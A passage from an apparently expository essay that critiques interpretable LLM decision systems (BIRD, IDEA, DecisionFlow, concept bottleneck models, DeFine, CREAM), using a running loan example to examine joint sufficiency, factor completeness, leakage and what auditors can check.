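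In another experiment, they replaced the LLM's forecasts with equal probabilities for all values of a factor. Accuracy fell from 40.8% to 32.5% with Claude 3, but only from 60.0% to 58.3% with GPT-4. An auditor who checks GPT-4's forecasts may therefore be checking numbers that make little difference to how often it picks the best fruit.

### When the LLM does the arithmetic

*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses an explicit formula, but in its medical test the LLM works it out. A medic can save only one of two patients, and the instructions name a principle to follow, such as fairness or saving the most lives.

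The LLM lists attributes of each patient, such as medical condition and cause of injury, and gives each attribute a weight from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the principle. The system discards attributes weighted below 0.3, and the LLM scores the patients on the rest. The final prompt tells the LLM to calculate each patient's total by putting the scores into the formula, then choose the patient with the higher total.

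In one of the paper's examples, a bomb has exploded at a festival and the principle is to do the most good overall. One patient is a bystander with severe fractures who may die even with treatment. The other is probably the bomber, who has stopped breathing but would recover quickly. The totals are

bystander: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.625

suspected bomber: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62

The first term is for medical condition and the second for the chance of survival. The LLM chooses the suspected bomber.

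Anyone can check this arithmetic and see that the chance of survival has a weight of 0.85 for one patient and 0.9 for the other, for no obvious reason. A bank that weighted income differently for two applicants would have to explain why. The difference doesn't change the result here, since an equal weight would only raise the bystander's total to 0.63, but it could decide a closer case.

Chen and colleagues also report a case in which the LLM correctly calculated 1.26 for one strategy and 1.17 for the other, then chose the one with 1.17. A line of code that picks the larger number would not make this mistake. The written formula makes the mistake easy to spot, but an auditor has to check every decision for such mistakes, whereas they could check the code once.

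Much of the weighing happens before the formula is applied, when the system discards attributes whose weights fall below a cutoff. With GPT-4o, average accuracy on the triage cases was 79.3% at a cutoff of 0.3, compared with 59.5% at 0.1 and 61.5% at 0.5. If the LLM gave collateral a weight of 0.29, the 0.3 cutoff would remove it from the loan calculation, and any collateral the applicant offered later would not be counted.

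To support their claim that the process is transparent, Chen and colleagues asked three people to check each step in 80 cases. The scoring and filtering step was the least accurate. Dividing the work into steps let the checkers see where errors occurred, whereas with a direct answer they could only have found that it was wrong.

### Learning the weights from past cases

A trained layer gets its weights from labelled examples, which for a bank would be past loan applications and its decisions on them. The weight on collateral then reflects how much collateral counted in those decisions, including any unfair ones, whereas in IDEA it reflects the LLM's assessment of how much collateral matters.

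The Text Bottleneck Models of Ludan and colleagues keep the trained part outside the LLM. According to *ClinStructor* (2025), an LLM first proposes concepts, such as "service" or "food quality" for judging whether a review is positive. A simple model learns to predict the label from these concepts. The LLM then uses the examples this model gets most wrong to propose further concepts, and the process repeats.

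This could help find a missing factor. Suppose the model keeps refusing applicants whom the bank accepted, and most of them are long-standing customers. The LLM might then add "length of relationship with the bank", which IDEA's four factors leave out. But this only works with a record of real decisions.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes models in which GPT-4 scores each text on each concept and a linear model combines the scores. An outsider can recompute the linear combination by hand, but the scores depend on GPT-4. Querying GPT-4 this many times is also expensive, and the tests used only about 250 texts per dataset.

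Sun and colleagues put the concepts inside the network instead. A small language model such as RoBERTa or GPT-2 turns the text into a list of numbers. A concept layer converts these into one number per concept, called an activation, and a final linear layer takes a weighted sum of the activations.

Here is how that might look for the loan, again with invented numbers. The activations are 0.8 for stable employment, 0.6 for credit history and 0.1 for collateral, the weights are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.9, and the constant is −1:

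1.5 × 0.8 + 1.0 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 − 1 = 0.89

This log-odds value corresponds to a probability of 0.71. Anyone with the activations and weights can repeat the sum. If the bank publishes the network, they can also run it on the application and get the same activations. That is harder to guarantee for an LLM that a company runs on its own servers and may update. But nobody can work out by hand why the collateral activation is 0.1.

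Correcting the activation is also harder than changing a factor from 0 to 1. When the applicant shows the bank the deeds to the garage, someone has to choose a new activation for "sufficient collateral", and the factor's name doesn't determine the right value. An activation of 0.6 gives a probability of 0.79, while an activation of 1 gives 0.85.

Sun and colleagues train the concept layer on a target activation for every concept in every text. They ask ChatGPT to list concepts for each class, which produced 208 concepts for a set of film reviews. They then use a separate model to measure how close each text is in meaning to each concept, and this similarity is the target.

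They then correct each text's targets by setting the target to zero for any concept that ChatGPT listed under a class other than the text's true class. On the film reviews, this raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.1%, close to the 94.6% of an ordinary fine-tuned model.

However, the correction can make the concept labels describe the application less accurately. Suppose that the bank approved an applicant who had no collateral. "Insufficient collateral" belongs to the list for refusals, so the correction sets it to zero for this applicant, even though the application shows no collateral. The layer learns to activate the concept only when the bank refused the loan. A low value for "insufficient collateral" may then mean little more than "this looks like an approval". The improvement in accuracy doesn't show whether the correction made the labels better or put the verdict into them, because either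 would raise accuracy.

Sun and colleagues base their claim of interpretability on two human evaluations. In one, people rated how well a concept's name fitted the texts that activated it most. In the other, they chose the better of two models' explanations. Sun and colleagues report average ratings 1.5 times as high as those of earlier methods.

They call both evaluations tests of faithfulness, but the comparison measures which explanation people prefer, and people may well prefer a wrong one. The design is a better argument for faithfulness, because the explanation lists the concepts with the largest product of weight and activation, and the final layer adds up these products.

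### Naming the concepts afterwards

*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) starts without a list of concepts. It attaches small modules to several layers of a language model. Each module condenses its layer's output into a few numbers, which learned gates then filter. The final prediction depends only on summaries of these numbers, but the rest of the network still passes on its full internal representation, so the processing that leads up to the prediction is not limited to them.

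The network learns to predict the right label, with penalties for concepts that overlap. These penalties help reduce the kind of double counting found in BIRD. The concepts get names only after training. An LLM proposes a name for each concept based on the phrases and texts that activate it most, then checks the name against them.

For the bank, one concept might respond to "permanent contract" and "same employer since 2011" and be named "stable employment". It might also respond to the name of a large local company, which the label wouldn't reveal. An auditor therefore has to check what else the network learned, whereas in Sun and colleagues' method, where the name comes first, the check is whether the network learned what the name describes. Naming concepts afterwards also means that the bank's lawyers have no list of factors to approve in advance.

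Ranjbar and colleagues warn that a convincing name for a concept can mislead people if little evidence supports it, and they don't expect every concept to have a clear name. They test whether the prediction uses the concepts. For each text, they remove the concepts that most support the predicted label and compare the effect with that of removing the same number at random. If the targeted removal changes the output much more, the prediction relies on those concepts.

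Some difference is almost inevitable, since the test selects concepts by how much they support the output. The test is still a useful check for concepts that play no part in the prediction. Ranjbar and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the concepts are named correctly.

They describe their system as a trade-off between accuracy and auditability. Its accuracy is close to an ordinary model's on toxic comments but lower on a set of fine-grained emotions, especially the rarer ones.

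### Giving the factors back to the LLM

*Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind IDEA) replaces the last layer of an image classifier with an LLM. To identify a bird, a trained network first predicts attributes such as bill colour and eye colour. The LLM then receives the names of the attributes predicted to be present, some worked examples and a shortlist of species, but not the picture. An ordinary linear classifier produces the shortlist, so the LLM doesn't do all of the weighing and can't choose a species that the classifier has left out.

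The main benefit is that people can correct the system in plain language. In the paper's example, the network wrongly reports that a crested auklet has black eyes and a black bill, and the LLM identifies it as a rhinoceros auklet. A user can supply the right colours, as with any concept bottleneck model. The user can also mention a forward-curving feather on the head, which isn't among the network's attributes. A formula would have no weight for this feather, but the LLM can already associate it with a species. Similarly, a loan applicant could mention their fifteen years as a customer and an LLM could take this into account, although nobody could say how much it counted.

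In another version of the example, the user keeps the attributes unchanged but tells the LLM not to rely on one or two of them. The LLM switches to the crested auklet, even though the factor values are the same. This is convenient for the user, but an auditor has no fixed rule to recompute. The auditor is left with the analysis the LLM writes with each answer, which is the same kind of paragraph the bank got from a direct answer.

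The flexibility seems to improve accuracy. The LLM identified 81.5% of birds correctly and the linear layer 75.2%, using the same predicted attributes. Part of the gain may come from information about birds in the LLM's training data.

*DeFine* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) allows a more direct comparison because it weighs the same factors in several ways. The task is to predict how a company's share price will change in the 30 days after an earnings call, in which executives discuss the latest results with investors. The five possible answers range from "strong sell" to "strong buy".

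GPT-4o reads the transcript of the call and rates the possible values of 15 factors, such as financial health and supply chain. The system converts its phrases into points, from 1 for "very unlikely" to 6 for "very likely", and divides by the total for the factor. If a factor has two values, and GPT-4o rates one "very likely" and the other "very unlikely", the first gets a probability of

6 / (6 + 1) ≈ 0.86

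This scale can't express certainty. Even if an applicant's payslip left no doubt about their job, stable employment would get at most 0.86.

DeFine then finds the five past calls with the most similar factor probabilities. The LLM picks the one that it considers closest and makes a recommendation. In a variant called DeFine-BT, a Bradley–Terry model trained on past price changes gives each factor value a weight, and a formula multiplies the weights by the probabilities and adds them up. Hu and colleagues also tested the LLM without the past calls:

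| What weighs the 15 factors | Accuracy | F1 score, averaged over the five answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLM without past calls | 22.3% | 17.3% |
| Formula (best version of DeFine-BT) | 27.4% | 24.5% |
| LLM with five past calls | 29.6% | 23.7% |

The formula did better than the LLM without past calls and about as well as the LLM with them. It had some help, because the system used the true number of cases for each answer to decide how many to predict. All three methods were less accurate than answering "strong buy" every time, which would have been correct for 34% of the test cases. The comparison gives no strong reason to prefer either the formula or the LLM.

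But a reader can examine the formula's weights. For companies that sell everyday goods, one of the strongest reasons to buy is a natural disaster with a major impact, which has a weight of 0.036. Hu and colleagues suggest that such events let investors buy at a low price. However, 0.036 is also the highest weight in the table for these companies, and each of the 33 factor values would have a weight of about 0.030 if they all counted equally, so the formula hardly distinguishes between a disaster and the other factor values.

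Nobody can debate the LLM's weighing in this way. Hu and colleagues report that the LLM's recommendation matched the outcome of the most similar past call in 69% of cases. In the other 31%, the only explanation for the departure is the justification the LLM wrote.

An auditor could get around this problem if the LLM received only a few factor values. As in IDEA's probing, the auditor could ask the LLM about all sixteen combinations in the loan example. If the answers stayed the same when the auditor repeated the questions, the resulting table would be a decision rule that anyone could apply. This wouldn't work for the bird example, because 112 attributes have far too many combinations to test.

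It wouldn't work for DeFine either, because the prompt also gives the company's name and the date of the call. Hu and colleagues chose test calls from after the LLM's training data ends, so that data couldn't include what the share price did. But the LLM may still have learned a lot about the company from earlier data. Two companies with identical values on all fifteen factors could therefore get different recommendations, and the factors wouldn't explain why.

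## What joint sufficiency means and how far it holds

BIRD and IDEA, unlike DeFine, give the same probability to two applicants who have the same value for every factor, whatever else their applications contain. This is right only if nothing else in the applications matters, which is the assumption of joint sufficiency.

### The step that needs it

In symbols, the assumption is

P(outcome | f, case) = P(outcome | f)

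for every set of factor values f that the case allows. Another way to put it is that the conditional mutual information between outcome and case, given the factors, is zero. This quantity measures how much someone who already knows the factor values would still learn about the outcome, on average, by reading the application.

Without this assumption, probability theory gives

P(outcome | case) = Σ_f P(outcome | f, case) · P(f | case)

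This holds for any list of factors, even a useless one, as long as each factor has exactly one value. Dropping "case" from the first term in the sum gives the equation that BIRD and IDEA share, but that step requires joint sufficiency.

In the appendix to the BIRD paper, Feng and colleagues justify this step by saying that the case description already contains the factor values. This shows only that f adds no information once the case is known, whereas the formula requires that the case add no information once f is known. They assume this earlier in the paper, where they say that the outcome doesn't depend on any factor outside the list. The formula is valid given that assumption, but the derivation provides no separate reason to believe the assumption.

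The assumption also covers factors that the application doesn't mention. If the form omits collateral, using the formula means assuming that the bank would only need to find out about the collateral and could then ignore the rest of the form.

Joint sufficiency differs from conditional independence, which concerns the other term, P(f | case). Stable employment and adequate income tend to go together, so they aren't independent, but for some loans they might be jointly sufficient. Stable employment and sufficient collateral might be nearly independent but not jointly sufficient, because they leave out the applicant's debts. IDEA's way of filling in missing values doesn't assume independence, but it still assumes joint sufficiency, since better sampling can't make up for a factor that isn't on the list.

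### Sufficient for what?

The assumption can mean four different things in the loan example:

| The factors are sufficient for | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| the world | Among real applicants with the same factor values, the rest of the application doesn't help predict who gets the loan | Long-standing customers get loans more often than new ones with the same values |
| the LLM's judgement | The LLM would give the same rating from the factor values as from the whole application | The rating rises when someone adds "customer for fifteen years" |
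| the text | Every relevant statement in the application belongs to some factor | The sentence about the fifteen years belongs to none |
| the policy | The bank has decided that only these factors may count | Nothing, though the bank can change its policy |

The claim about the world can be true when the claim about the LLM is false, and vice versa. If the LLM's decisions don't depend on the fifteen years, the four factors could account for them completely and still predict the bank's decisions badly. If the LLM's decisions depend on the applicant's first name, which the bank's officers ignore, the factors might be sufficient to predict the bank's decisions but not the LLM's.

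The claim about the world also needs care, because the formula only concerns what the case description contains. If the applicant lost their job yesterday and this isn't on the form, the bank will overrate the application, but so would anyone who read the whole form. The factors haven't lost any information that was in the description.

A bank can also make its factors sufficient by policy. If the policy says that only employment, credit history, debt and collateral may count, two applicants who match on all four have an equal claim to a loan, and the fifteen years are irrelevant by definition. But 0.67 is then only a score under the bank's rules, not a probability estimate, and someone at the bank has to defend leaving out everything else. In BIRD and IDEA, the LLM writes the list of factors, so the list isn't policy until someone with the authority to adopt it does so.

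In IDEA's coverage check, the LLM looks for relevant details in the text that no factor captures. When it finds no more, He and colleagues treat the list as jointly sufficient. This tests whether the factors cover the text, but their formula requires more. Because the rule is fitted to the LLM's ratings, 0.67 is more naturally read as a summary of what the LLM thinks, which requires the factors to be sufficient for the LLM's judgement. If 0.67 is instead a forecast, they have to be sufficient for what happens in the world.

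A list can easily pass the coverage check and fail on both of these. If one applicant has worked for the same firm for twenty years and another finished a probation period last month, an LLM could reasonably record both as "stable employment: 1". That factor covers each statement about work but loses the difference between the two applicants. A list can also fail the check without losing anything useful. If the fifteen years as a customer only matter because they show a record of repayment, "positive credit history" may already contain everything useful about them.

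The same LLM writes the list and judges whether it is complete, so it is likely to overlook the same things both times. He et al. acknowledge this, describing the assumption as strong and saying that the LLM's criticism of its own list isn't enough to verify it.

### When one applicant in five is different

Suppose that a thousand applicants share all four factor values from the loan example. Of these, 200 are long-standing customers, and the bank's records show that 87% of them got their loans. The other 800 are newer customers, and 62% of them did. (These figures are invented.) The overall rate is

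0.2 × 0.87 + 0.8 × 0.62 = 0.67

so a rule fitted to these records gives everyone 0.67. On average this is exactly right, since 670 of the thousand got a loan. However, it is 20 percentage points too low for the long-standing customers and 5 points too high for everyone else. If the bank approves only applicants above 0.7, it refuses all thousand, including the 200 whose own rate is far above the line. An auditor who recomputes any of these decisions will get 0.67 again and find nothing wrong.

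The conditional mutual information in this example is about 0.04 bits, or 4% of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when someone knows the factor values. An average over all applicants can be tiny while a minority of them get badly wrong probabilities, so this small number does not show that the factors are sufficient for practical purposes. Recht raised the same difficulty about judging predictions only on average.

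A rule fitted to an LLM's ratings might not even get the average right. When the LLM rates a hypothetical applicant from four factor values, it has no records to average over, so it may fill in the missing details with those of a typical applicant. If that typical applicant is new to the bank, the rating might correspond to 0.62 for everyone with those four values.

### Measuring completeness

Researchers had tried to measure whether a list of concepts was complete before anyone built these systems. Yeh and colleagues proposed a completeness score in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They wanted to know whether the concepts that someone had found inside a neural network were enough to account for its predictions. As *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) writes it, the main term of the score is

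sup_g P[ y = argmax h(g(c(x))) ]

Here x is the input, such as an image, and c(x) is the list of its concept scores. The function g turns those scores into an estimate of the network's internal features, and h is the last part of the network, which turns features into a probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, y is the correct class, and "sup" means that the score uses the best g available. In their experiments, Yeh and colleagues trained a small network with 500 hidden units to serve as g. If the concepts are complete, the network is as accurate with the features rebuilt from the concept scores as it is with the original features.

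They also point out that someone can leave the network out and measure how well the concepts predict the labels in a dataset, which tests whether the concepts are sufficient for the world rather than for the model. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that a user who gets a low score label more concepts and try again.

Yeh and colleagues illustrate the need for a completeness score with an "exclusive or" function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. If each concept is present half the time, independently of the other, knowing one still leaves a 50% chance of either output, while knowing both determines it. Completeness is therefore a property of the whole list, and checking whether each factor seems relevant can't establish it.

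However, the score wouldn't notice the long-standing customers. For a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction, *An Axiomatic Approach* proves that the main term reduces to

½ + ½ Σ_ℓ |E[h | c = ℓ]| · P(c = ℓ)

where h is +1 for a yes and −1 for a no, and ℓ runs over the two values of the concept. Let the concept be "long-standing customer" and apply the formula to the thousand applicants, with the bank's decision in the place of the model's prediction. The average of h is 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74 for the long-standing customers and 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24 for the others, so the result is

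½ + ½ (0.74 × 0.2 + 0.24 × 0.8) = 0.67

Someone who knew nothing about customer history and always guessed "approved" would also be right 67% of the time. Adding the missing factor doesn't improve the score, because both groups are more likely than not to get the loan, so the best guess stays the same. A completeness test based on the share of correct verdicts can therefore miss a factor that shifts the probability by 25 points. Much of the evidence about the factors in BIRD and IDEA comes from such tests.

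### A factor that answers the question

Sufficiency is also too easy to achieve. Suppose the bank replaces its four factors with a single one, "approval is warranted". The LLM reads the application and answers 1 or 0, and the rule approves every applicant with a 1. This factor is sufficient as an account of the LLM's judgement, since nothing else in the application can change the verdict once the LLM has answered. But it doesn't explain the judgement, because the bank is again asking the LLM for a direct answer and the rule only repeats it.

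Some real factors come fairly close to this. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the question is whether someone who graduated from college in 2019 could have competed in the 2015 Olympics. The factor with the largest effect is "timeline permits participation", and deciding that it holds already answers most of the question. This factor raises the probability of a yes by 34 percentage points on average.

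The other two factors are whether the person was the right age and whether the dates of their education fit. IDEA gives a probability of 0.73, and He and colleagues count the answer yes as correct. But there were no Olympic Games in 2015. None of the three factors covers whether the event took place, and the omission is easy to miss because the list looks so reasonable.

One useful test of a factor is whether two people who disagree about the loan could still agree on the factor's value. They could probably agree on whether the applicant has a permanent contract. They would be less likely to agree on "low overall risk", and they couldn't agree on "approval is warranted" without settling the loan decision itself. But the factors people can agree on tend to be narrow, so a list needs many of them to cover everything that matters. A broad factor such as "low overall risk" brings the list closer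 to sufficiency by moving the difficult judgement into factor determination, where the auditor can't follow it.

A list of factors can also be sufficient without being understandable. Yeh and colleagues warn that if concepts make no sense to people, a high completeness score for them may mean that the network relies on something hard to explain. So a high score is useful only if someone outside the system can understand and check the factors.

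### When no factor matches

BIRD's "unknown" answers give a rough idea of how often a list of factors written in advance fails to fit the case. With Llama-3.1, BIRD matched no factor in 19.0% of cases in PLASMA (questions about everyday plans), 27.1% in COMMON2SENSE (commonsense comparisons) and, as noted earlier, 34.0% in TODAY. The rates were higher with Llama-2, at 54.0% in TODAY and 34.6% in COMMON2SENSE.

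These figures include only complete failures. If a description contains five relevant facts and BIRD matches one, the case doesn't count as unknown, even though the other four have no effect. But some of the unknown cases may come from the matching step, which accepts a value only if the text clearly implies it. When Qiu and colleagues forced BIRD to match at least one factor, nearly all of its unknown answers disappeared without any change to the list.

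Feng and colleagues measure accuracy only on cases where BIRD doesn't return "unknown". They argue that this is fair because BIRD returns "unknown" without seeing the right answer, and because a user can always fall back on chain-of-thought prompting, in which the LLM reasons in writing before it answers. This is a reasonable way to compare two methods on the same cases, but those cases are the ones that the factors fit best, so the accuracy figures show little about how BIRD would do on all cases.

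They also analysed cases where, using Llama-2, BIRD was wrong and chain-of-thought prompting was right. The most common problem, found in 56.7% of these cases, was that the factors and their values didn't cover everything in the case description. In 30%, the LLM had chosen a value that the description didn't imply, and in 13.3% the final probability was inaccurate.

The choice of cases makes this figure hard to generalise, though. With chain-of-thought prompting, the LLM is given the whole description, so it probably beats BIRD mostly in cases where the missing details mattered. The percentages would also fit a sample of only 30 cases. And a right answer from the LLM doesn't prove that it used what the factors missed. In another of the paper's examples, the LLM correctly says that a sauce will be hotter with habanero peppers than with jalapeños, but only because habaneros are hotter in general.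 It ignores the detail that the recipe uses a lot of them.

A factor's list of values can be incomplete, just as the list of factors can. For the question about carrying a cup, Llama-2 gave the factor for weight and size three values: light and small, heavy and large, and medium. A small cast-iron cup fits none of these. Llama-3.1 included "small and heavy" and "large and light", as well as a factor that Llama-2 left out, the space in which people have to carry the cup. This suggests that better LLMs write more complete lists, but a person who had only Llama-2's list might not have thought of the cast-iron cup either.

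### What the credit analysts would have added

He and colleagues tested their assumption by asking three credit analysts to list the factors that matter for the German loan applications, without showing them the LLM's list. The analysts listed nine factors and the LLM listed seven, with six in common.

He and colleagues report this as an overlap of 85.7%, meaning that the analysts also named six of the LLM's seven factors. The LLM therefore listed little that the analysts left out. Completeness depends instead on how many of the analysts' factors the LLM found, which was six out of nine, or 67%.

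The three missing factors were the applicant's existing relationship with the bank, the state of the regional economy, and the quality of any guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the borrower doesn't). He and colleagues conclude that LLMs systematically neglect relationships and context. Three factors from one kind of decision are weak evidence for a general tendency, but the €5,000 loan example also omits the applicant's relationship with the bank.

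Adding the three factors raised accuracy on the German data by 2.3%. He and colleagues take this modest gain as a sign that the original list already included the main factors, but the gain may understate how much the added factors matter. If a loan record doesn't describe the regional economy, that factor stays undetermined however important it is. A factor can also shift many people's probabilities without changing which verdict is more likely to be right, as the thousand applicants show.

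To test less complete lists, He and colleagues then removed one factor at a time and refitted the rule. Accuracy on the German data fell by 3.2 percentage points on average, with the largest drop, 8.4 points, from removing employment stability. The average drop was 1.8 points on TODAY and 1.4 on COMMON2SENSE. They suggest that the losses are small because the remaining factors partly stand in for the missing one. That is plausible, but it limits what the test can show. If "stable employment" and "regular salary" are both on the list, removing either one barely reduces accuracy, even if removing both would reduce it severely.

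In another test they removed more and more of the factors:

| Factors removed | German loans | TODAY | COMMON2SENSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 68.9% | 75.0% | 95.1% |
| 15% | 67.1% | 73.8% | 94.2% |
| 30% | 64.8% | 71.5% | 92.6% |
| 40% | 60.2% | 68.3% | 89.1% |
| 50% | 54.1% | 63.7% | 84.5% |

Accuracy falls slowly until about 30% of the factors are removed, then falls faster. With half of them removed, accuracy on the loans is little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

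He and colleagues say that they removed the factors with the largest weights first, but the figures don't fit this. With seven factors, 15% is about one factor, and removing the first 15% caused a drop of only 1.8 points. In the other test, removing stable employment alone, which has the largest weight of the credit factors they report, caused a drop of 8.4 points. The small initial drop looks more like the result of removing the least important factors first. In that case, the table shows that IDEA can do without its minor factors, which is much less reassuring than being able to do without its major ones.

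He and colleagues also sorted 50 wrong answers from each dataset by the part of the system that caused them. For their largest LLM, they attributed 31.6% to factor determination, 42.8% to the decision rule, and 25.6% to the averaging over missing values. They had no category for a missing factor, so any errors it caused must have been counted under these three. Some may well be among the decision-rule errors. They attribute the decision-rule errors to the rule's limitation to pairs of factors. But when they replaced the rule with a small neural network without this limit, in a test with a smaller LLM, average accuracy rose by only 0.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

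### Three cases

He and colleagues illustrate the assumption with one case in which they think it holds and two in which it fails. In the first, the question is whether a drink will get colder when someone puts ice in it. The factors are whether the ice is colder than the drink, whether they have enough contact, and whether the drink is above its freezing point. IDEA assigns "yes" a probability of 0.94. He and colleagues say that these factors fully describe the physical process. They nearly do, but they omit other sources of heat, such as a hot stove under the drink.

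The second is the €5,000 loan, which He and colleagues call a partial failure because they consider 0.67 too low for someone who got the loan and had been a customer for fifteen years. The factors do omit how long the applicant had been a customer, but the outcome doesn't prove that the probability was wrong. If 0.67 were right, about two in three such applicants would get the loan, and this one could be among them. To show that the rule underrates long-standing customers, the bank would need records of many applicants who match on all the factors but differ in how long they have been customers.

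The third case is a prediction of whether a technology company's shares will rise in the week it reports earnings. All four factors are favourable: the earnings beat expectations, analysts are positive, the sector is rising, and the wider economy presents no obstacle. IDEA gives a rise a probability of 0.81, but the shares fall. He and colleagues attribute the error to signals from the options market, where traders were betting on a fall. No factor included these signals, and the coverage check did not detect the omission because the LLM had no access to options data.

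But if the options data weren't in the case description, joint sufficiency as He and colleagues define it hasn't failed. The factors may contain everything in the description about the shares, and an LLM answering directly would have lacked the same data. The loan is the clearer violation, because the application included the fifteen years and the factors left them out. The bank can fix that by adding a factor, but a factor for options trading would be useless until somebody supplied the data.

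### Accepting the gap, or declining to answer

He and colleagues' main defence is that an incomplete list of factors makes the results only gradually worse. They expect serious failures mainly when a decision depends on live outside data or on relationships the description only hints at. If they are right, a bank could tell in advance which decisions to keep away from the system.

However, average accuracy doesn't show which people the errors harm. In the example of the thousand applicants, nearly all the harm from a missing factor falls on the long-standing customers. Average accuracy can decline slowly even when the system treats one recognisable group badly every time.

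Abstaining is more cautious, because a system that returns "unknown" avoids inventing a probability and lets a person take over. But BIRD's figures show that it would hand over between a fifth and a third of cases. If those cases go to the same LLM with chain-of-thought prompting, as Feng and colleagues suggest, the decisions come without any factors, and the auditor has only the LLM's written reasoning to check.

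BIRD also abstains only when no factor matches. The €5,000 loan matches four factors, so the missing one would never make BIRD answer "unknown". Qiu and colleagues define "unknown" more broadly, so ANCHOR can also abstain when neither outcome reaches a chosen probability, although they switched this option off in their main test. With a threshold of 0.7, the loan at 0.67 would go to a loan officer. But the threshold detects probabilities close to 50%, not missing information. The shares at 0.81 would pass, and so would an applicant whose factors all look excellent but whose application mentions a pending lawsuit that no factor covers.

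Another option is to ask for more information before deciding. Feng and colleagues use BIRD to pick the most important factor that the description leaves open and turn it into a yes-or-no question. Across 250 commonsense cases, people preferred BIRD's question in 52.8% and the one the LLM wrote directly in 32.8%. This works well for gaps in the application, but BIRD can only generate questions about factors already on its list, so it might produce one about collateral but never one about how long the applicant has been with the bank.

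### Adding factors, before or after seeing the case

A longer list could remedy this, but adding the analysts' three factors to the LLM's seven raises the number of combinations for the German loans from 128 to 1,024, and IDEA's limit of 256 ratings covers only a quarter of them. The number of possible pairwise interactions rises from 21 to 45.

A longer list of factors also has more overlap, so trying to make the list jointly sufficient can undermine the independence that some formulas rely on. Matching more cases also doesn't mean judging them well. The version of ANCHOR without clustering matched 98.8% of cases but had the lowest score in Qiu and colleagues' tests with the larger LLM.

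BIRD's list of factors can't change to suit a particular case, which helps explain its many unknown answers. IDEA allows such changes, but this defeats part of the purpose of having a list.

The LLM might read an application that mentions a recent divorce and add the factor "stable family circumstances". If the previous applicant had also been through a divorce but the LLM didn't add the factor then, perhaps because that application was strong in other respects, the bank would have judged the two by different rules. An LLM that already leans towards refusal could also keep adding factors for unfavourable details until the refusal looks inevitable. The coverage prompt doesn't guard against this, since it shows the LLM the application and both possible outcomes together.

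It isn't clear how often IDEA's list would change in practice. He et al. describe the check for one case description at a time. But when they calculate costs, they spread the work of writing factors and rating combinations over a thousand cases, which makes sense only if those cases share a list.

A bank could try to combine the benefits of both approaches by keeping the list fixed for a period and recording every statement that no factor covers. If many applications mentioned how long the applicant had been a customer, the bank would add that factor for everyone and rerun the earlier decisions. Feng and colleagues note that BIRD can add factors later by recalculating only the parts they affect. The fifteen-year customer might still get the wrong answer at first, but the bank would have a record of what it had ignored, and every applicant would face the same rule.

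### A channel for everything else

The last remedy is to accept that the list is incomplete and let the remaining information reach the decision by another route. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called CREAM, which splits a network's representation of an image into two parts. One part must pass through named concepts, while the other, called the side-channel, goes straight to the final prediction and contributes one number for each class.

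They tested it on small pictures of clothing, with a list of concepts that they knew to be incomplete. A picture of a T-shirt has the concepts "clothes" and "tops", but so do pictures of pullovers and shirts, so the concepts can't tell the three apart. The results show how much this matters:

| What the prediction uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concept values only | 60.0% |
| CREAM, predicted concepts only | 57.1% |
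| CREAM, predicted concepts and side-channel | 92.4% |
| An ordinary network with no concepts | 92.7% |

The 60% in the first row is a direct measurement of insufficiency. Even with every concept value correct, the list supports no better accuracy than that with the simple predictor that Kalampalikis and colleagues used, while the full image supports over 90%. BIRD and IDEA don't come with an equivalent figure for loans, because nobody has recorded the true factor values. (An ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 91.2% on the same incomplete list without any side-channel, which should be impossible if its concept values contain only what their names say. This is a sign of leakage.)

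The side-channel recovers nearly all the lost accuracy, and it seems to do so where the concepts are insufficient. Kalampalikis and colleagues found that its contribution varied a lot for T-shirts and shirts, which the concepts confuse, and hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which the concepts identify on their own. But the part of the prediction that separates a shirt from a T-shirt is unnamed, and users can't correct it. When a user changes a concept value, the side-channel's contribution stays the same.

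There is also a risk that the network will ignore the concepts and send everything through the side-channel. To discourage this, Kalampalikis and colleagues switch the side-channel off at random during training. They measure the result with a ratio they call concept channel importance,

CCI = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_y)

where φ_c and φ_y are the contributions of the concepts and the side-channel to the network's predictive power. A value near 1 means that predictions depend mostly on the concepts. Near 0, correcting a concept changes nothing. They recommend keeping it above 0.5, and in their tests corrections improved accuracy more when the ratio was higher.

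In the loan example, a side-channel would add one more term to the rule. Suppose the four factors give the applicant a probability of 0.67, and "everything else in the application" adds 1.2 to the log-odds, which raises the probability to 0.87. The auditor can see that something outside the factors moved the result by 20 percentage points, which IDEA's rule would never show. But the applicant can't contest a number that might stand for their fifteen years as a customer or for their postcode. A good overall CCI describes the system's predictions in general, so the unnamed term could still decide this application even if the factors dominate most others. The bank would therefore have to report the term's size for every application.

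## Whether factor values mean what their names say

Information that no factor covers can also reach the decision through the factor values, where it is less visible than in CREAM's side-channel. The LLM may give an applicant a 0 for "sufficient collateral" because it misread the application, or because something else in it, such as a recent divorce, made the LLM less favourable on every factor. The bank would still take the 0 to mean that the applicant has too little property to secure the loan. Researchers call it leakage when a value carries information that doesn't belong to its name.

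### Misreading the case

He et al. compared IDEA's factor determination with human judgement in 150 cases, 50 each from COMMON2SENSE, PLASMA and TODAY. Three annotators marked every factor in every case as positive, negative or undetermined. They agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.76 (0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

| LLM | Correct among the three answers | Correct on whether the text settles the factor |
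|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 79.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 86.3% | 91.5% |

The gap between the columns is the share of readings in which the LLM correctly judged that the text settles the factor but chose the opposite value. For the larger LLM, this share is 5.2%. In its other errors, it either assigned a value when the text didn't settle the factor or assigned none when the text did.

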